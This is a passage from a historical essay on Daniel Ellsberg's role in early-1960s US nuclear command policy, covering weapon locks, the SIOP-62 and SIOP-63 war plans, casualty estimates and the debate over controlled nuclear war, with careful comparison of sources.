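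*Six Decades of US-Japanese Government Collusion* includes the recollection of another witness, Stewart Engel, a junior naval officer who visited Iwakuni in late 1959. He saw a rusting landing ship with no sailors on deck and two heavily armed Marines on guard. When he asked what the ship was for, he heard the electronics story but did not believe it, since nobody could have carried equipment aboard. He learned about the bombs only later.

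Edwin Reischauer, the American ambassador to Japan, negotiated an agreement in April 1963 that let nuclear-armed warships pass through Japanese waters. But according to Ellsberg, Reischauer did not learn of the ship at Iwakuni until 1966, through a leak to his office. He threatened to resign unless the Navy removed the ship, and it left for Okinawa in 1967.

Japan Press Service's *US Navy LST with nuclear weapons deployed to Iwakuni in 1960s* quotes a secret telegram of May 13, 1966, from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commander in the Pacific. According to the telegram, embassy staff in Tokyo knew of the arrangement, as did Japanese officials who had negotiated the 1960 security treaty. Their knowledge stayed off the record at Japan's insistence. The telegram reported on talks with Ambassador Reischauer, and the military had an interest in saying that his own staff had known. The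 telegram still supports Ellsberg's main claim. It also suggests that Ellsberg was wrong if he thought the ship was a purely military secret, since some civilians knew about it even though, by his account, Reischauer did not. The telegram does not show whether anyone in the White House knew.

### Iklé's study and the first locks

Fred Iklé, another RAND analyst, had studied unauthorized use a year before Ellsberg went to Kadena. Unlike Ellsberg, who examined the chain of orders, Iklé looked at the weapon and the people with access to it. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors. These keep a warhead from firing until they detect conditions that occur only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight.

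Sensors are a good defense against a fire, a fall or a saboteur in a storage bunker. They would have done little to stop a pilot at Kunsan, because flying to the target and dropping the bomb produces the conditions they detect. A lock would have stopped him unless he had the code. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* quotes Iklé's later recollection that "one man alone could have triggered an unauthorized nuclear detonation." Iklé dated the lack of locks to the years before 1957, but that cutoff is too early, since he was still proposing them in October 1958.

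Kennedy's administration adopted the idea in stages, through three orders that appear in the document library of The President and the Bomb. A June 1962 memorandum covered "permissive links," an early name for Permissive Action Links, for nuclear weapons in NATO. A March 1963 order gave the project the highest national priority, and another that August dealt with Minuteman, the Air Force's new long-range missile. None of their titles mentions the Pacific, where Ellsberg had done his fieldwork.

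No released record appears to credit Ellsberg with the locks. He claimed only a small part, saying he had pressed for them "along with a lot of others higher than me." Iklé has the better claim to early influence because his study came first and historians of nuclear safety regard it as a key document, though he too was contributing to a discussion already under way.

Installing a lock did not guarantee that it would prevent an unauthorized launch. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara decades later that the locks on those missiles had been useless because everyone knew the combination. McNamara, who had thought the locks essential, answered that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," according to Blair's account in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?*. When Ellsberg repeated the story, he said the code was eight zeros.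 The Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code.

### The military's case against locks

The services objected that a lock could stop a valid order as well as an invalid one. This objection had some merit in the western Pacific, where radio links failed so often that a code held only in Washington would sometimes have been out of reach even in peacetime. This would have happened far more often in a war, when an enemy would attack the transmitters. The Navy made the same argument about its submarines, which might lose contact altogether, and by Ellsberg's account it kept locks off them until the 1990s. He thought some officers also wanted to keep the president from interfering once they believed the time had come to attack.

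The objection to locks is strongest for submarines, which are hard to reach by radio and whose captains already need their crews' help to fire a missile. It is weakest for the planes at Kadena. An F-100 pilot had no crew to check him, so a lock would have added the most protection there.

The government can meet this objection by keeping the codes at several headquarters, so that the loss of Washington does not disable the weapons. But then people at those headquarters can unlock weapons without the president, and the government has to decide how far down the chain of command to distribute the codes, much as Eisenhower had to decide how far down to delegate permission. Ellsberg said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, every American weapon now had a lock. He thought what mattered was how far down the combinations were held, and he was sure that people outside the White House had them too.

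## The 1961 guidance for the general war plans

Locks and codes could keep an officer from starting a nuclear war on his own, but they did not change the war plan a president could order, which from April 1961 was SIOP-62. That spring Ellsberg drafted guidance meant to replace it.

### One plan, however the war began

By Ellsberg's account, the planners envisioned general war starting in one of three ways. The United States might strike first when a conventional conflict, perhaps over Berlin, escalated. It might try to preempt a Soviet nuclear attack that seemed imminent, or it might retaliate after one. The target list was the same in all three cases. It included cities as well as military sites, in China as well as the Soviet Union, even if China was not involved in the conflict. The planners held no forces in reserve. How the war began affected only the number of bombers and missiles available.

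*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), a briefing prepared for Kennedy that September, confirms most of this. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole," either in retaliation or to preempt a Soviet attack. Its fourteen "options" differed only in how long the forces had had to prepare. Under Option 1, with almost no warning, 1,004 bombers and missiles would carry 1,685 weapons. Under Option 14, after at least fourteen hours of preparation, 2,244 bombers and missiles would carry 3,267 weapons. Every weapon system due to become ready while the plan was in effect already had a target. The targets were an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial sites, a formula that Eisenhower had approved in February 1960.

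The plan was somewhat less rigid than Ellsberg suggested. Missiles had one set of targets for preemption and another for retaliation. The president could spare the Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe, apart from their air defenses, and could order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. But the Chiefs warned of "grave risks" if he did. Later waves of bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy the defenses in their path, and weapons held back might not survive on the ground. Nobody could quickly rework the plan after the order went out.

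The briefing mentions no ready-made way to leave out China. General David Shoup, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, was disappointed that the plan had a single target list for the whole Sino-Soviet bloc, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history of the period.

Ellsberg exaggerated slightly when he wrote that the targets included every Soviet and Chinese city. A Joint Chiefs of Staff report of June 1961, summarized in Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), lists 295 cities as targets for the full force, including almost all Soviet cities of 50,000 people or more. About 800 out of 1,000 aim points were military, as Ellsberg acknowledged.

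### What Ellsberg's draft proposed

McNamara disliked SIOP-62 from his first briefing on it, in early February 1961. He put a revision of the BNSP on a list of 96 tasks for his staff. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the job went to Nitze, who passed it to his deputy Henry Rowen, and Rowen gave it to Ellsberg because Ellsberg was one of the few civilians who had studied the war plans closely.

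Ellsberg finished a version on April 7, according to Fred Kaplan's 1983 history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, as quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus. The text on Ellsberg's website, on the page *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017), is dated May 9. The Pentagon sent the Joint Chiefs a draft on May 5, so the Chiefs must have been responding to a slightly earlier text.

SIOP-62 would have struck cities in the first attack. Ellsberg wrote that the United States "does not hold all the people of Russia, China" or the satellites responsible for what their governments did, so killing as many of them as possible was not an American objective. His draft would have withheld attacks on cities at first, "while retaining U.S. ready residual forces to threaten those targets." The Soviet government would then have had a reason to stop fighting, because it could still save its cities.

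This threat would work only if the United States still had weapons to carry it out. Under SIOP-62, the country would have launched every weapon it could, so Ellsberg asked for a reserve that could survive the first exchange.

Ellsberg stressed the need for a command system that would survive a Soviet attack, because a reserve force is of little use if nobody can give it orders. SIOP-62 did not provide such a system. He had learned from his work in the Pacific how often commanders lost contact even in peacetime.

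The draft provided a way to stop the war through controlled responses and pauses for negotiation. SIOP-62 allowed no pause and made Soviet government headquarters a priority target, although only a surviving government could order its forces to cease fire. In the memo accompanying the draft, the Pentagon asked for options that would spare such headquarters.

The same memo asked for options to leave out one or more countries in the bloc. This would have let a president fight the Soviet Union without also attacking China.

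Under the JCS plan that governed the SIOP, any direct battle between American and Soviet forces would have set off the nuclear attack, according to Kaplan. Even a clash on the road to Berlin might have counted. While the draft was circulating, Ellsberg urged officials across Washington to change the definition of general war so that a limited fight could stay limited. His clearest success came in January 1962, when the next version of the JCS plan recognized that some engagements with Soviet forces might not be "sufficient cause" for general war. But Ellsberg was not alone in wanting the change. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had called for raising the threshold for nuclear weapons on February 4, and Kennedy wanted stronger conventional forces.

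Ellsberg expected the military to attack the draft, so he wrote an informal companion paper comparing the existing plans with the new requirements. Bettencourt's note for the University of Massachusetts archive, *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements*, describes the paper as a precaution. Ellsberg had good reason to make the comparison, because the Chiefs soon argued that their plans were already more flexible than they looked.

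### How many people the plan would kill

Later in the month when he drafted the guidance, Ellsberg wrote a question asking the Joint Chiefs how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if their plans for general war were carried out. Air Force planners had told him that nobody had ever worked this out. He left out other countries so that the Chiefs could not ask for more time to count the dead in places such as Albania. He expected them either to admit that they had no figure or to improvise one that was absurdly low. Either answer would have embarrassed them and helped McNamara change the plans.

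Robert Komer, a member of Bundy's staff, sent the question in Kennedy's name. About a week later he showed Ellsberg the answer, a graph on a single sheet marked for the president's eyes only. It showed deaths rising in a straight line from 275 million within hours of the attack to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and fallout. Ellsberg then drafted a second question, about the rest of the world. The reply added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, at least 100 million in mostly neutral neighbors such as Finland, Austria and India, and possibly 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind.

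The estimated deaths, none of them from Soviet weapons, total 325 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 625 million, or 525 million if the wind kept fallout away from Western Europe. Ellsberg put the total at "roughly 600 million."

The government does not appear to have released either reply, and the graph in Ellsberg's 2009 article is his own reconstruction. But other official estimates for the Soviet Union and China are public, including one from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that studied nuclear war for the National Security Council. The subcommittee briefed Kennedy in July 1961, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

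| Estimate | Attack assumed | Deaths in the Soviet Union and China |
|---|---|---|
| JCS reply, as Ellsberg recalled it | US first strike | 275 million, rising to 325 million |
| SIOP planners, quoted by Kaplan | Full force | 285 million, plus 40 million badly injured |
| SIOP planners, quoted by Kaplan | Alert force only | 175 million |
| JCS report of June 1961, summarized by Burr | Full force | About 212 million |
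| Subcommittee briefing of July 1961, from the National Security Archive | Retaliation for a surprise attack in 1963 | 143 million after one month |

Kaplan's figures come closest to Ellsberg's. Kaplan's dead and injured add up to 325 million, the number at the end of Ellsberg's line, so both may come from the same calculation. The June report is harder to reconcile with Ellsberg's memory. The Joint Chiefs produced it only weeks after their reply to Kennedy, but it gives 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese dead. Burr also gives the Soviet share as 54 percent of 217 million people, which would be 117 million, but even that leaves the total about a fifth below Ellsberg's 275 million. The two estimates may differ in their treatment of fallout or in the period they cover.

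The figures for other countries are more doubtful. The Subcommittee's 1958 study put the population of the whole communist bloc at 952 million. Subtracting the 217 million Soviet citizens and 650 million Chinese in the June report leaves about 85 million people. Ellsberg's figure of 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe would therefore exceed the region's entire population. The June report projected only about 2.6 million casualties in Poland.

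Ellsberg's figure of 100 million deaths in neutral countries also conflicts with the planners' rules, which limited fallout on friendly and neutral populations. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that SIOP-62 met the limits because many of its bombs would explode in the air instead of on the ground. But the planners assumed only one weapon would reach each aim point. For the next plan, they added up the fallout from all the weapons and could not stay within the limits everywhere. Neutral countries were therefore in more danger than the rules suggested, though this does not establish Ellsberg's number.

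Official records thus support a death toll of more than 200 million in the Soviet Union and China, while the total of 600 million comes only from Ellsberg's account. The true toll could have been higher than any of these estimates. Ellsberg cites research by Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, showing that the planners left out deaths from fire because fire was harder to predict than blast. He thought including them would have raised the total to a billion or more.

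### Lemnitzer's answer

McNamara had already asked the Joint Chiefs in early March for a doctrine of controlled responses and negotiating pauses. They replied on April 18 that this would not be feasible before the mid-1960s and that trying it now could "gravely weaken" deterrence. On May 5 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, sent them the draft BNSP and asked what could be done sooner, including whether they could hold back a reserve, avoid cities and government centers, and leave out individual countries.

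In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied on their behalf. He accepted the draft's general aims, including greater control and less unnecessary destruction, but had "serious reservations" about it. He argued that announcing a policy of restraint would make the American threat less credible, and that such a policy would work only if the Soviets and America's nuclear-armed allies adopted similar ones. After a Soviet attack, with headquarters and communications in ruins, commanders would need a simple plan and would have no time to work out what the enemy intended. Many military targets were also so close to cities that bombs could not destroy one without the other. In his view, until American forces were better able to survive an attack, they could hold back only as far as military necessity allowed.

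Some of these objections depended on the weapons of 1961 and would weaken as missiles in submarines and underground silos replaced bombers on open airfields. The need for Soviet restraint was a more lasting problem, because no American plan could guarantee that restraint.

Lemnitzer also maintained that the existing plans had more options than their numbering suggested, and he promised to label them more clearly. He offered a limited number of new options in SIOP-63, the next plan. His position on command was close to Ellsberg's. All the senior commanders he had consulted saw an urgent need for command and communications that could survive an attack.

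The BNSP itself never took effect. Nitze's office circulated a further draft on May 19, and the Joint Chiefs wrote a rival version, which Lemnitzer planned to deliver by hand so that Nitze's office could not block it. The Chiefs' advisers complained that the civilian draft put too much weight on avoiding casualties and too little on "the all-important will to win." McNamara reportedly thought finishing the BNSP was not worth "six-eight weeks of arguing," according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. In August he put it aside to deal with the Berlin crisis and the budget. The State Department produced several more drafts, but in January 1963 Kennedy canceled Eisenhower's policy without replacing it.

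### What changed in SIOP-63

The instructions for SIOP-63, which McNamara and the Joint Chiefs settled in October 1961, kept much of the draft's approach. The plan took effect on August 1, 1962, and divided the attack into three tasks. Task I was to destroy the bloc's nuclear forces, and Task II was to destroy its other military forces outside major cities. Task III covered military targets inside cities, along with selected industry and government centers. The president could combine the tasks in five ways.

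| Option | How the war begins | Tasks carried out | Tasks held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US preempts a Soviet attack | I | II and III |
| II | US preempts a Soviet attack | I and II | III |
| III | Warning that an attack is under way | I | II and III |
| IV | Warning that an attack is under way | I and II | III |
| V | Warning that an attack is under way | I, II and III | None |

The new plan answered several of Ellsberg's complaints. A president could withhold the attack on cities and, under every option, could leave out China or any satellite state. Task I excluded national military headquarters so that there might be someone left to negotiate with.

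It went less far on reserves and command. The Strategic Air Command's historians found only "some limited capability" for a protected reserve, mainly aircraft held back when the United States struck first. There were too few missiles to hold any in reserve. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, a former deputy director of the planning staff, doubted that communications would hold up under nuclear attack. Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use Option III, and the planners assigned forces to it last. Where options conflicted, they gave priority to Option V, the full attack. The forces set aside for Task III had to be large enough to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities.

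### Ellsberg's share of the change

The idea of sparing cities did not originate with Ellsberg. William Kaufmann, another RAND analyst, had been briefing the Air Force on it for years, building on work by his colleagues Bernard Brodie and Albert Wohlstetter. He presented it to McNamara on February 10, 1961, and McNamara understood it so quickly that the briefing, planned for four hours, ended within one. McNamara sent his request to the Joint Chiefs in March, about a month before Ellsberg finished his April draft.

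The plan also had critics in the government and the military. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, had objected to its excessive destruction before it took effect. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, cited the damage done by the small Hiroshima bomb to show "the extremes to which we have gone." Felt's own representative on the planning staff wanted its whole approach reexamined.

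Ellsberg turned these ideas into guidance that commanders could be told to follow. Kaufmann assumed that a president or Secretary of Defense would make a considered decision to use nuclear weapons, but Ellsberg had seen in the Pacific how their control might fail. The Strategic Air Command's historians describe the May papers as the first detailed account of the administration's thinking on general war to reach the commanders, though they attribute the draft to McNamara's office rather than to Ellsberg. He can fairly be credited with helping to write the policy behind SIOP-63, but not the plan itself.

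### Could a nuclear war be controlled?

McNamara argued publicly for controlled options at the University of Michigan in June 1962. He said that if war came, the main objective should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilians. The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, giving Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities." If deterrence failed, even an imperfect chance of stopping the war early might save tens of millions of lives.

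Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, drew a different conclusion, telling his colleagues on July 1 that the aim was to get people "used to the idea that nuclear war will take place." He also suspected McNamara of preparing the way for a larger arsenal. He had some reason for this suspicion, since a strategy of attacking weapons requires more American weapons each time the Soviets add to theirs.

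The Joint Chiefs doubted that the Soviets would recognize an attempt to spare their cities. With some 800 military aim points, many near cities, an attack confined to military targets might look much like a total one. Fallout would still kill many millions, so in the Chiefs' view sparing cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure." During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States made it harder for the Soviets to spare American cities by moving some bombers to civilian airfields close to large ones.

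The Berlin crisis gave some support to the fear that limited options would make nuclear war more tempting. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, proposed an alternative to SIOP-62. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary written for General Maxwell Taylor, describes it as a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Weapons and Warfare traces the proposal to the ideas of Kaufmann and Ellsberg and says it was expected to kill a few million Soviets, with two to fifteen million American deaths if some Soviet weapons survived. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel, called the aide who brought him the paper crazy. Nitze opposed the idea because a few surviving weapons might destroy New York or Washington. The episode shows that officials might consider a smaller attack as a usable option but could still reject it.

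McNamara soon lost faith in the strategy. Even before his Michigan speech, he had noted that military position after a nuclear war meant little to him if each side could destroy the other's civilization. By August 1963 he was judging how many weapons the country needed by "assured destruction," the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still inflict unacceptable losses.

In 1961 Ellsberg accepted nuclear deterrence and wanted to make it less indiscriminate. He later came to think that the new options had not removed the old danger. In 2009 he wrote that massive attacks on cities almost certainly remained among the choices in both American and Russian plans. By then he also knew of the nuclear winter studies, which began to appear in 1982–83 and suggested that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, ruin harvests and starve billions. That risk made the distinction between military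 and city targets matter less, since strikes on bases in or near cities could also set those cities on fire. In *Omnicide*, an excerpt from his 2017 memoir, he concluded that the United States and Russia "each have an actual Doomsday Machine."
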